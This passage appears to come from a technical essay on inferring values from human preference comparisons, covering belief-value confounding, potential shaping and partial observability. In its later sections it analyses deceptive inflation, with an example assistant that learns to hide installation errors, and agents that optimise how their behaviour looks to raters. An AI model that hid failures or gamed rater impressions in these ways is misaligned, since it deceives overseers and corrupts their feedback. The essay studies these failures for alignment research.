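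So a learner that assumes cumulative advantage may predict the answers just as well as one that assumes bootstrapped return, but the two infer different things from them. The first learner calculates $V_*$ from the reward function using its own world model, so it assumes that the rater shares this model. Suppose the rater wrongly thinks the row wraps around, while the learner's model is correct. The rater considers a move left from cell 1 optimal. In the learner's model, this move only pushes the robot against the wall, so the learner can fit the rater's answers only by giving reward for pushing against the wall. An agent trained on this reward and starting in cell 2 would go left and stay at the wall forever.

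A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits $V$ as a separate unknown, so it can assign cell 1 a high value estimate while keeping the reward at the treasure.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their regret score assumes people can recognise the best play, but they also found that it predicted human choices better than partial return. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) requires less of raters, assuming only that they can estimate how the agent will carry on, with an error of at most $\nu$. Later rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so in a clip of $L$ steps this error counts for at most $\gamma^{L-1}\nu$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit is 96 per cent of $\nu$ for a clip of 5 steps and 61 per cent for a clip of 50. But longer clips allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time, and in a simulated running task the best clip length increased with the viewing time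 available.

This method weakens the effect of the rater's mistakes but doesn't separate them from the rater's values. The experiments also don't show how well it works when raters have false beliefs, because the simulated raters in the robot tasks took their estimates from what the agent did next.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy's theorem is about when a learner that assumes bootstrapped return will find the right values. It connects a rater's preferences between clips, which a trainer can observe, to the rater's preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories that never end. Preferences between lotteries describe what the rater wants in the long run, but nobody could show a rater an endless trajectory or a distribution over such trajectories.

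The first axiom states that some reward function expresses the rater's preferences between lotteries. The lottery with the higher average reward per step is better, and if the averages are equal, the one that gains more along the way is better. Savage derived his utilities from simpler conditions on preferences, but Marklund and Van Roy assume a reward function and leave such a derivation to future work.

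The second axiom connects the two sets of preferences. For some fixed policy and world model, the rater must prefer clip A to clip B exactly when they prefer the lottery that starts with A and continues under that policy and world model to the lottery that starts with B and continues the same way. We can think of the policy and world model as the future the rater imagines, which may be entirely wrong.

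However, it must be one in which the clip has no permanent effect, so that the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state doesn't depend on where the agent starts. A chess rater meets this condition if they imagine that a new game follows each win or loss. A rater doesn't meet it if they think a wrong turn would trap a robot in a ditch forever, while a correct turn would keep it on the road forever.

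Given these axioms, at least one combination of rewards and value estimates fits the rater's preferences between clips, and the rewards in every such combination also express the rater's preferences between lotteries. In chess, the clips must therefore contain enough information to distinguish the rater who likes captures from the one who only wants wins. For example, the raters could compare a game in which the agent takes the queen and loses with one in which it loses without taking the queen. The rater who likes captures prefers the first game, and the other has no preference.

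Raters who score clips by partial return ignore the future, so their value estimates are zero. The second axiom seems to exclude them because these estimates may not match any future they could imagine. Marklund and Van Roy solve this by adding a fictitious state with no reward. These raters then make the same choices as raters who imagine that the agent moves to this state after every clip and stays there.

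### How the proof separates rewards from beliefs

The proof begins with the rater's true reward function $r$ and the average reward per step, $\bar r$, that they expect in the long run. Adding up rewards forever can give an infinite total, so Marklund and Van Roy measure each reward relative to $\bar r$. The total from the start of the clip is then finite:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\right] + \tilde V(s_T),$$

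where $\tilde V(s_T)$ is the total relative reward that the rater expects after the clip. It follows from the axioms that the rater prefers whichever clip has the larger sum. This sum is a bootstrapped return, so at least one combination of rewards and value estimates fits the rater's preferences. The rater's beliefs affect the rewards in it only through $\bar r$, which is the same for every state and action.

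We still need to show that no other combination of reward function and value estimate fits the rater's preferences but implies different values. Suppose that $r'$ and $V'$ also reproduce those preferences. The value estimate cancels among clips that end in the same state, so the old and new reward functions must rank these clips the same way. They must therefore have the same best and worst state-action pairs. We can rescale both functions so that the worst pair has reward 0 and the best has reward 1.

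Suppose an action between the best and the worst is worth 0.7 under $r$ and 0.5 under $r'$. Compare a long clip that repeats this action at every step with an equally long clip that has the best action in 60 per cent of its steps and the worst in the rest. The first clip is better under $r$ and the second is better under $r'$, so $r$ and $r'$ can't both fit the rater's preferences. The new rewards must therefore equal the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

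In this argument, having the best action in 60 per cent of the steps serves the same purpose as a 60 per cent chance on Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel. Their wheel didn't determine people's true beliefs, but the proof succeeds here because clips can show outcomes that have already happened, and nobody's probabilities affect how much these count. If Ruth and Carl compare a collapse they can see with various sure losses, their answers will show that she considers a collapse as bad as losing 10 and he considers it as bad as losing 100.

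The later version of Carl, to whom everything matters ten times as much after a collapse, would also reveal this, though not through bets. He would care much more about a delivery made after a collapse than about the same delivery made while the bridge stands.

The theorem therefore relies on raters being able to judge every sequence of states and actions, including sequences that could never occur. In the row of seven cells, the proof might need a clip in which the robot moves from cell 3 to cell 4 ten times in a row without going back. Savage's constant acts also required people to have preferences about impossible things. The logistic rule makes the problem less serious because how often the rater chooses each clip then reflects the size of a difference, so shorter clips can be enough.

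The added constant is harmless in a task that never ends, because every policy receives it at every step. Knox and colleagues point out that it can reverse the goal of a task that ends at different times. If each step towards a goal gives a reward of -1 and we add 2 to every reward, the agent earns 1 per step and does best by never arriving. To use the theorem for such tasks, a trainer has to let the agent keep collecting the constant after it arrives, or shift the rewards so that the finished state gives 0.

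### Two simulated raters

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated raters. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, with a reward of 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both believed the robot had a 90 per cent chance of moving closer to the goal at each step and would otherwise stay put. But one believed the walls were solid, while the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side.

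The first rater expected a robot in the bottom left corner to take about 8.9 steps to reach the goal, while the second expected 2.2. Both thought the robot would eventually earn 1 at every step, so relative to this average, both valued the goal at 0 and every other cell at −1.

The raters compared three-step clips of the robot wandering at random and chose between them by the logistic rule. The learner fitted one reward and one value estimate for each cell, or 50 numbers. Marklund and Van Roy left out pairs of clips with the same ending, since including them would have made the task easier. With about 15,000 comparisons, the typical error in the rewards fell to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learner found the same reward function from both raters' choices.

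Multiplying the first rater's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower, probably because large differences in expected future reward make choices nearly certain. An extra reward of 1 raises the chance of choosing a clip from 50 to 73 per cent if the two clips are otherwise equal, but only from 99.97 to 99.99 per cent if the clip already leads by 8. Giving both clips the same ending removed this effect and sped up learning.

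The simulation confirms that the method can work with short, physically possible clips, but not that it would be practical. It used 15,000 comparisons for only 25 cells, while Knox and colleagues' dataset of human judgments contains 1,812. The simulated raters also followed exactly the rule that the learner assumed.

### When the learner assumes the wrong score

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens with unlimited data when the rater uses one score and the learner assumes another. The table shows when the learned rewards match the rater's values. Its entries for raters who use cumulative advantage are for a learner that has the true transition probabilities.

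| Rater uses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

For a learner, assuming bootstrapped return is never worse here than assuming the alternatives. If the rater ignores the future, the learner can set all value estimates to zero. Otherwise, a learner that assumes partial return may put the rater's expectations into the reward function. Marklund and colleagues prove that with one-step clips, those expectations can completely replace the rewards.

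Assuming that raters compare clips by cumulative advantage can produce a bad policy if they actually compare them by partial return. In one example, an agent can be in a good state or a bad one, and at each step it can stay or move to the other. The reward is −0.1 for staying in the good state, 0 for leaving it, and −1 for each step in the bad state. A rater who compares one-step clips by partial return prefers the clip in which the agent leaves the good state. Under the cumulative advantage assumption, this preference implies that leaving is the better decision, so the trained agent moves to the bad state.

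The middle row shows that bootstrapped return doesn't protect against every false belief. If the rater scores decisions, their beliefs affect the score of each action inside the clip as well as the estimate for its end. This does no harm if the beliefs are correct, because training an agent on advantages instead of rewards changes the value of every policy by the same amount. But the learner may reward an action for a result it doesn't produce if the beliefs are false. The rater who thinks the row wraps around would give full marks to a robot pushing against the left wall, even if the clip showed it going nowhere.

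A result by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggests that the learner can't always correct for this, even if it knows exactly what the rater believed. They consider rewards that may depend on the next state, and data that depend on the rewards only through $Q$-values. If an agent learns from such data in one environment and then works in another, its rewards could be almost anything wherever the two environments differ.

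The rater imagines that the robot can go through the wall to the treasure, but in the real environment it would hit the wall. The rater's judgments show how much they would like the robot to reach the treasure this way, but not how much they would mind it hitting the wall, because they never considered that possibility.

### Moving content between the reward and the value estimate

The Alignment Theorem assumes that the rater can compare clips with different starting states, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose instead that both clips always start in the same state, as when a rater compares two ways of playing on from one chess position, and that the reward may also depend on the next state. Then we can choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, and define

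$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s).$$

This change to the reward is called *potential shaping*. When we add up the extra terms over a clip, each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The new value estimate subtracts $\Phi(s_T)$, so the clip's score changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ in total. Both clips start in $s_0$, so the difference between their scores doesn't change, and neither does the probability of any choice. If we choose $\Phi = V$, the value estimates become zero and everything the rater expects from the future becomes part of the reward.

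In a deterministic world, the current state and action determine the next state. The same ambiguity can then arise even if the reward depends only on the state and action, as long as the rater sees only clips that could occur in that world. Marklund and Van Roy also suggest extending their score with a separate number for each starting state, to cover more kinds of raters. The ambiguity would then return for clips with different starts, because the new number could absorb $\Phi(s_0)$.

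Skalse and colleagues find a similar contrast for raters who use partial return and the logistic rule. If these raters compare every possible fragment of a trajectory, including single steps with an empty fragment, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. Comparisons of only complete trajectories from the task's starting states leave potential shaping undetermined.

This ambiguity doesn't matter for choosing a policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential shaping never changes which policy is best, and that no other kind of addition to the reward guarantees this without more knowledge of the environment. By the same telescoping sum, the extra rewards over a whole task add up to $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the start. $\Phi$ at the start is the same for every policy, and $\Phi$ is zero once the task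 is over, so every policy's total changes by the same amount. In a task that never ends, the extra total stays bounded, so it doesn't change the average reward per step. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that shaping and rescaling the reward correspond exactly to shifting and rescaling the total rewards of trajectories.

The chess rater from the earlier example gives a win 10 and expects 5 before the queen's capture and 7 after it. With $\Phi = V$, the capture earns a reward of 2, which looks the same as the reward from a rater who likes captures. But if the agent goes on to lose, it moves from a position worth 7 to a finished game worth 0, for a shaped reward of −7. Its total is then −5, the same as if it had lost without capturing the queen. If it wins, its total is 5 whether or not it captured the queen. An agent trained on the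 reward of the rater who likes captures would keep the 2 points even if it lost.

The learner must set the value estimate for a finished game to zero, because nothing follows it. If the learner could set this estimate freely, it could move the 10 points for winning out of the reward and into the estimate. The model would still fit all the rater's choices, but an agent trained on the learned reward would not be rewarded for winning.

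Even false beliefs are harmless once they are part of the reward in this way. Suppose we shape the treasure rewards using the estimates of the rater who thinks the row wraps around. The robot then gets 0 for stepping from cell 2 to cell 1, and −2 for stepping to cell 3. But at the left edge, it loses 1 each time it pushes against the wall. If it turns back, its total by the time it reaches the treasure is −5, compared with −3 if it goes right from the start. A robot that knows there is a wall will therefore go right. The shaped reward depends on where each move actually took the robot, whereas a rater who uses cumulative advantage judges the move by where they expected it to lead.

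However, anyone who read the shaped reward as a description of what the rater cares about would wrongly conclude that the rater likes the left edge.

### When the clip changes what the rater expects

The second axiom requires the rater to imagine the same future after every clip that ends in the same state. But a clip may be evidence about the future. Suppose two cars reach the same junction at the same speed, and one of them swerved on the way. A rater may think the steady car has a 1 per cent chance of crashing later and the other has a 5 per cent chance. If a crash is worth −100, the rater will score the swerving clip 4 points lower, even if they don't mind swerving.

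A learner that assumes the value estimate depends only on the final state has to attribute these 4 points to a dislike of swerving. A car trained on this reward would hit an obstacle rather than swerve if the penalty for hitting it were 3.

We could instead let the value estimate depend on the whole clip, which we can call $h$. But then any reward function $r'$ will fit, because we can define

$$V'(h) = V(h) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r'(s_t,a_t).$$

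We could set all the rewards to zero, or reverse them so that the rater seems to want crashes, and every clip would keep its score because the value estimate would offset the change. No amount of data would distinguish these reward functions. This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping because the reward functions can lead to completely different policies.

We can separate some of the rater's values from their expectations if we know which features of a clip change those expectations. Suppose the estimate depends on the final state and falls by a fixed amount for each swerve. From the data, we can then learn only the sum of this amount and the rater's dislike of a swerve, but we can still learn the other rewards. How well this works depends on whether we have listed the right features.

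A rater's uncertainty about the world becomes a problem when a clip changes the rater's beliefs. If a rater thinks there is an even chance that the row of cells wraps around, and that the robot knows whether it does, the rater's estimate for cell 1 is 6.5, halfway between 4 and 9. This estimate depends only on the final state, so the bootstrapped return still describes the rater's choices. But if a clip shows the robot pushing against the left wall without coming out on the other side, the rater lowers the estimate to 4. A learner that keeps it at 6.5 will attribute the difference of 2.5 to a dislike of walls.

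Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling raters who update their beliefs in this way as a possible extension. Their simulated rater's beliefs never changed, even though no clip showed the robot passing through a wall. Long before the 15,000th comparison, a real person would probably have begun to doubt that the robot could do this.

Raters probably also judge the agent's skill. Assmus and colleagues say one advantage of their score is that people can extrapolate from the behaviour they watch. In their method, each round of comparisons uses clips from a single policy, so one set of value estimates could be right for every clip in a round. But a rater who judges the policy from a few seconds of behaviour may form a different opinion of it after each clip. If the agent improves between rounds, even a rater who judges it perfectly will change their estimates, so a learner that combines the rounds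 needs separate estimates for each round.

The theorem also assumes that rewards depend on states the learner observes. Suppose passengers' comfort matters to the rater, but the recorded state contains only the car's position and speed. Two clips with identical records may then get different judgments, and a learner will either treat the difference as noise or attribute it to something correlated with comfort, such as low speed. Marklund and Van Roy call this a strong assumption and expect it can be relaxed, but they don't show how.

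### The beliefs that remain hidden

Even when the theorem holds, it recovers the rater's values and their value estimates, but not the world model behind these estimates. Let $p(s,s')$ be the probability that the rater gives to the agent moving from $s$ to $s'$ in the future they imagine. Then the value estimates satisfy one equation for each state:

$$\tilde V(s) = r(s) - \bar r + \sum_{s'} p(s,s')\,\tilde V(s').$$

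With three states, there are three equations. Each state has three probabilities that add up to one, so there are two unknowns per state and six in total. With 100 states, there are 100 equations and 9,900 unknowns.

For example, suppose a robot can be in a left, middle or right room, with rewards of −5, 0 and 5. One rater thinks it will never leave the middle room. Another thinks it will leave at once, with an equal chance of going left or right. Both think it will return from either side room at the next step. They both expect a long-run average reward of 0 and estimate the values of the three rooms as −5, 0 and 5. They will therefore make the same choices between all clips, although they disagree about what a robot in the middle room will do.

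The equations also don't separate the rater's beliefs about the agent from their beliefs about its surroundings. The second rater may think the robot chooses at random, or that it always tries to go right but the floor is slippery.

When only two things can happen next, one equation may be enough to work out how likely a person thinks each one is. If a collapse is worth −10 to Ruth, a safe crossing is worth 0, and she values the crossing overall at −2, then she gives a collapse a probability of 0.2.

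In larger problems, we would need to know what the same rater expects under different goals and policies. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study which world models give the same results when an agent uses them to update value estimates. They show that with $m$ suitably different policies and $k$ independent value functions, the transition probabilities still have at most

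$$|S|\left(|S||A| - mk\right)$$

degrees of freedom, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The model is fully determined when $m = |A|$ and $k = |S|$. For the three rooms, treating the robot's behaviour as a single action, we have one policy and two value functions: the rater's own, and a constant one, about which all models agree. This leaves three degrees of freedom, which matches the six unknowns and three equations.

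Grimm and colleagues see this as an advantage, since an agent with limited memory can use a simpler model if it gives the same values. We can also train an agent on the rater's values without knowing the rater's world model, because the agent should use its own anyway. But the rater's world model matters if we want to know which of their beliefs are false, or how they will react to news. If we told both raters that the door to the right-hand room was locked, the one who expected the robot to stay in the middle would keep their estimate and the other would lower theirs, but we couldn't predict from their earlier choices which rater would lower it.

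## Beliefs about what the clip shows

A rater can also be wrong about what has already happened. In 2017, Amodei and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes how raters watching the hand on video sometimes thought it was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. The raters approved, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

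A better camera would have helped these raters, but people sometimes can't judge what they see even when nothing is hidden from them. Lang and Forré also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which people lacked the time or skill to check a language model's answers and programs, and overrated them.

### Who gets the credit for a grasp

Suppose a clip shows a hand hovering in front of a ball, which looks the same on video as a grasp. A rater values a grasp at 1 and hovering at 0. The rater is 80 per cent sure that the hand has grasped the ball, and so gives the clip a score of 0.8.

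One learner takes the rater's score at face value. It reads the hand's position from the simulator and gives hovering a value of 0.8. Real grasps look the same to the rater, so they get 0.8 too. If three in ten attempts to grasp the ball knock it away, and the rater sees this and gives those attempts 0, then trying to grasp earns 0.56 on average, and the agent will learn to hover.

Another learner knows that the rater was 80 per cent sure. If $g$ is the worth of a grasp and $h$ the worth of hovering, this learner has the equation

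$$0.8\,g + 0.2\,h = 0.8.$$

One solution is $g = 1$ and $h = 0$, but $g = 0$ and $h = 4$ also fits. To choose between them, the learner needs another clip, such as one from the side, where the rater can see that the hand is hovering and rates the clip 0. Then $h = 0$, so the reward for grasping is $g = 1$. An agent trained on this reward will try to grasp the ball.

This learner has kept what the rater wants and discarded the rater's mistake. But it couldn't have inferred the figure of 80 per cent from the scores. If someone had told it that the rater was only 50 per cent sure, it would have concluded that a grasp is worth 1.6, which fits the scores just as well. The agent would then be willing to do damage worth 1.5 to grasp the ball, which the rater would hate. As with Ruth and Carl, the learner can infer only the product of a probability and a worth from the score.

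### What a rater makes of a log

Lang and colleagues work out the general case. Their raters compare records of complete trajectories, so they don't need to add an estimate of what comes next, as in a bootstrapped return. For each record $o$ that a rater might see, the rater has a probability $B(s \mid o)$ for each sequence of states $s$ that might have produced it. These probabilities form a matrix $B$, with a row for each record and a column for each sequence. If $G(s)$ is the total reward of a sequence, then the rater's score for a record is

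$$(BG)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

and the rater chooses between records by the logistic rule. The rows have to add up to one, but the beliefs in them can be as foolish as we like.

A standard learner assumes that the rater saw everything, and so gives each sequence the score of the record it produced. An agent trained on these scores maximises how good its behaviour looks. Let $J$ be the average total reward that a policy really earns, $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average score it gets, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates it. Then

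$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

Suppose no policy both looks best to the rater and is actually best. Switching from the best policy to the best-looking one then raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the rater must overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the switch *deceptive inflation* if the new policy looks better and the rater overestimates it more, and *overjustification* if the new policy earns less real reward and the rater underestimates it less. They prove that at least one of these must happen whenever the same states always produce the same record.

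Their example of the assistant that hides error messages shows both failures. The assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10, a failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. The assistant has to decide whether to hide errors before it knows if there will be any. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater assigns some probability to a hidden failure and the rest to the assistant not having tried.

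The table compares two cases. In one, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the rater's suspicion is 50 per cent. In the other, it installs successfully 10 per cent of the time and the suspicion is 90 per cent.

| After installing the driver | Real worth, 50% case | Apparent worth, 50% case | Real worth, 10% case | Apparent worth, 10% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
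| Try CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the 50 per cent case, the assistant learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. Hiding them would stop being the better strategy only if the rater's suspicion exceeded 5/6. In the 10 per cent case, the assistant should stop, but a rater that suspicious would take stopping for a hidden failure. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that fails nine times out of ten, to show that it has nothing to hide. This is overjustification, and it results in a loss of 3.5. Making raters more suspicious can therefore prevent deceptive inflation but cause overjustification.

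A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences would give policies the right scores on average, even without seeing anything. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. The rater would also have to revise their beliefs about the agent each time training changed it.

### When knowing the beliefs is enough

Suppose we give the learner the correct matrix $B$. With unlimited comparisons, it can then work out $BG$ up to a constant. Some other total reward $G + G'$ will fit equally well if the rater expects the change $G'$ to be zero on average for every record, and if $G'$ is itself a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine $G$ up to a constant exactly when no change except zero meets both conditions:

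$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma = \{0\}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the matrix that turns rewards for states into totals for sequences, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ is the set of totals it can produce, and $\ker B$ is the set of changes that $B$ averages to zero.

The CUDA example fails this test. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant chose to hide errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases from the rater's answers. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, the learner could assign 110 to success when the assistant chose to hide errors and −90 to success when it didn't. The average is still 10, so this reward fits every answer. An agent trained on it would hide its errors, even though the learner knew exactly what the rater believed.

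In a similar example, the comparisons do determine the total rewards. An assistant installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a mathematics library. NumPy doesn't appear in the log if the installation succeeds quietly or if the assistant doesn't try. But the learner can work out what Python alone is worth from other logs. Some show a failed NumPy installation after Python is installed, and others show how much a failure lowers the reward without Python. Suppose a log with no trace of NumPy scores 2.5 more than Python alone, and the rater thinks there is an even chance that NumPy was installed. Then installing it quietly must be worth 5.

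At the other extreme, a screen could hide the robot hand completely. Every clip would look the same, so the rater would choose at random and any reward function would fit the feedback. We could reward grasping the ball, hovering in front of it or crushing it, so every policy would be optimal for some reward that fits. Lang and colleagues find a case where some rewards that fit the feedback produce worse policies than the standard learner does, although that learner ignores the rater's beliefs.

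Lang and colleagues also compared the standard learner with one that knew the rater's beliefs, using a simulated rater in four versions of the installation examples. The standard learner never found the best policy, while the other found it in three versions. In one of these three, according to the theory, the feedback didn't determine the answer, and they attributed the success to luck.

If the true $B$ passes the test but the learner's copy of it is slightly wrong, the error in the learned totals is at most proportional to the error in $B$, but the constant of proportionality can be large. Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and the rater is 80 per cent sure that one occurred. If the learner uses 75 per cent instead, it estimates that a grasp is worth 1.07. If the rater is 10 per cent sure and the learner uses 5 per cent, the estimate is 2.

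### Features instead of state sequences

Nobody has a probability for every sequence of states that could lie behind a log of a thousand lines. Lang and Forré instead suppose that raters think in terms of *features*, such as whether the hand is holding the ball or whether a program has a security hole. Feature $i$ is present in trajectory $\xi$ with a true strength $\lambda_i(\xi)$, but a rater who sees the record $o$ believes that its strength is $\epsilon_i(o)$. If $r_i$ is the reward for the feature, then

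$$\text{true total} = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\,r_i, \qquad \text{rater's score} = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,r_i.$$

A learner given the believed strengths can solve for the rewards from the scores, then apply those rewards to the true strengths. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a rater scores three programs and misses the security hole in program A.

| Program | True features | Features the rater believes in | Score |
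|---|---|---|---|
| A | works, security hole | works | 3 |
| B | works, simple | works, simple | 4 |
| C | works, security hole | works, security hole | −2 |

From the scores of A and B alone, the learner can infer that working is worth 3 and simplicity is worth 1. But the reward for a security hole could be any number, because the rater has never knowingly judged one. Lang and Forré use the term *ambiguity* for the set of changes to the true totals that would leave every score the same. Program C's score removes the ambiguity by showing that a security hole is worth −5. The learner can then correct A's score from 3 to −2, even though the rater never noticed A's security hole.

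A belief model is *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. This holds if we can write the true features of every possible trajectory as a weighted sum of the features the rater believed the recorded trajectories had. Raters don't have to spot every flaw, but they must at least sometimes believe that each kind of flaw is present.

Knowing something about the rater's values in advance can make up for missing records. For example, if we know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, we can infer how much a child would like a scary story from her ratings of stories with moral lessons.

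### Models that cover the rater's

Lang and Forré accept that we will never know exactly which features a rater uses, so they ask when a different belief model can replace the rater's true one. One model *covers* a second if, for any rewards in the second, the first has rewards that produce the same true totals and the same scores. They prove that if a model is complete and covers the rater's true model, any rewards in it that fit the scores give the true totals.

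For example, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The rater watches from below, so can't tell which row the hand or the button is in. The rater also doesn't care about the scene's orientation, and distinguishes only whether the hand is on the button, beside it or diagonally across from it. The learner's model has all sixteen combinations of positions, but requires rotated and mirrored scenes to have the same reward. This model covers the rater's and is complete, even though the two models differ. Without the same-reward requirement, the learner could reward pressing in one scene and penalise it in the mirror image, because the two scenes look the same from below.

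Adding features to a model therefore doesn't always help. A larger model is more likely to cover the rater's model, but it is at least as ambiguous as any model it covers.

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal activity of a large AI model, which may represent many human concepts. In the simplest version, a learner fits the reward to the AI model's activity when the AI model is given only what the rater saw, then applies this reward to the AI model's activity when it is given the full record. This might work when the rater lacks information, but not when the rater has the information but can't understand it. For the second case, they suggest prompting the AI model to simulate a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

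### The belief model is an assumption

All these results divide a score into beliefs and values only after someone has described what the rater believes.

Lang and Forré argue that we can't infer a rater's beliefs from the scores alone. Take any values and any set of scores, and suppose that the rater uses a single feature called "goodness". Its true strength in each trajectory is how good that trajectory is under the chosen values, and its believed strength is the score the rater gave. This belief model fits the scores perfectly. A rater who gives every crash a high score might therefore hate crashes and be mistaken about how good each clip was. To rule this out, we have to know something about the rater's beliefs already.

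Scores can sometimes show that a belief model is wrong. If a learner assumed that the rater noticed the security hole in program A, then A and C would have the same features but different scores, which no rewards could explain. But a belief model that fits the scores may still be wrong. If a learner correctly assumed that the rater missed the hole in A, but wrongly assumed that the rater only half believed C had one, it would conclude that a security hole is worth −10, and all three scores would fit.

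Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study how much an inexact model costs when data are limited. In their setting, the true states are hidden, and the learner uses Bayes' rule and an imperfect model of the environment to estimate them from noisy signals. They assume that the preferences follow the beliefs one would get from the correct model, so the mistakes here are the learner's and not the rater's. With $N$ comparisons, $d$ reward features and an average belief error of at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is at most 1, the error in the learned reward is at most about

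$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + C_2\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. More comparisons shrink the first term but not the second. To halve the second term, the learner would have to cut its belief error to a quarter.

Their proof also depends on small errors not growing as the clip goes on. It therefore assumes that different states lead to overlapping sets of next states, so that the effect of an early mistake fades. This assumption excludes deterministic environments such as the row of seven cells, where a robot's position depends entirely on where it started and how it moved.

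The step from belief errors to reward errors depends only on the distance between the beliefs behind the preferences and the learner's estimate of them, so a similar bound should hold for raters with false beliefs if the learner can reproduce those beliefs closely. But while a learner can improve its model of the environment by collecting more data from it, it can't learn what a mistaken rater believes from that data.

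### Values that depend on the rater's concepts

Lang and Forré's method needs both the true and the believed strength of each feature. A simulator can record whether a hand is holding a ball, but people also care about things they can only infer, such as whether a friend is happy. John Wentworth argues in his post *The Pointers Problem* that human values are a function of such *latent variables*, which are quantities in a person's model of the world that the person doesn't observe directly.

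Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. He would rank a world with a genocide taking place out of sight about the same as a similar world without the genocide, although he would much prefer the world without it. Another post, *the pointers problem distilled*, concludes that an AI trained only on such rankings would optimise people's estimates of their values, so suffering would be acceptable as long as nobody could see it.

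Completeness partly solves this problem. If the person also judges worlds in which the genocide is visible, and the learner has the information that he was unaware of the hidden one, it can apply his verdict on the visible genocide to the hidden one. But the learner also has to choose the right feature. Suppose its list includes "the hand is holding the ball" and "the rater is confident that the hand is holding the ball". When the rater is 80 per cent sure, the believed strength of the first feature and the strength of the second are both 0.8. The two values are equal in every clip, so the scores can't show which feature the rater values. An agent that values the rater's confidence would move the camera if that made the rater more confident. Almost everyone wants the ball to be in the hand, but the learner has to get that information from something other than the scores.

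Commenters on Wentworth's post distinguished this difficulty from one in which the AI's model contains nothing that matches the person's concept. In the case of the ball, the AI has the right concept, and the problem is to direct the feedback at it. The follow-up post *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* treats the pointers problem as a cluster of related issues.

For an example of a missing concept, suppose a woman asks a robot to tend her grandmother's grave so that her grandmother's spirit can rest. If the AI's model contains no spirits, then the feature she cares about has no true strength in any trajectory. We could try to predict what she would want if she were better informed. She might lose interest in the grave, or she might still want it tended out of respect. We can't tell which from her ratings of the robot's gardening, and she may not know herself. One commenter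 suggested resolving such cases according to the person's preferences rather than a general rule for matching concepts. This seems right, but those preferences are also expressed in the person's concepts.

The split is still possible in some cases, because people and machines can agree closely enough about what counts as a ball, a bridge or a crash. But it is less well defined for a rater who cares about dignity or whether a spirit is at rest than for one who cares about a robot's grip.

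### Words that mix likelihood and harm

Asking raters to describe clips in words may not avoid these problems. Suppose trainers ask Ruth and Carl to rate how dangerous it is for the robot to cross the old bridge. If both rate danger by the harm they expect, they will both answer 2, although they disagree about how likely a collapse is and how bad it would be. A danger rating combines the two quantities we want to separate.

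If danger is one of the features, the learner needs a true figure for the bridge's danger to correct the raters' mistakes about it. That figure depends on whose values we use, and the learner was supposed to infer those values. Even with the true collapse probability, crossing is ten times as dangerous by Carl's values as by Ruth's. If a trainer supplied a single figure, the learner would be using the trainer's view of how bad a collapse is.

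People also don't always use "dangerous" to mean expected harm. Someone might call plutonium locked in a vault dangerous because of how much harm it could do. The same person might call an icy path dangerous because people often slip on it, though they rarely get more than a bruise. A learner that treated both labels as measuring the same quantity would misjudge the person's beliefs, their values, or both.

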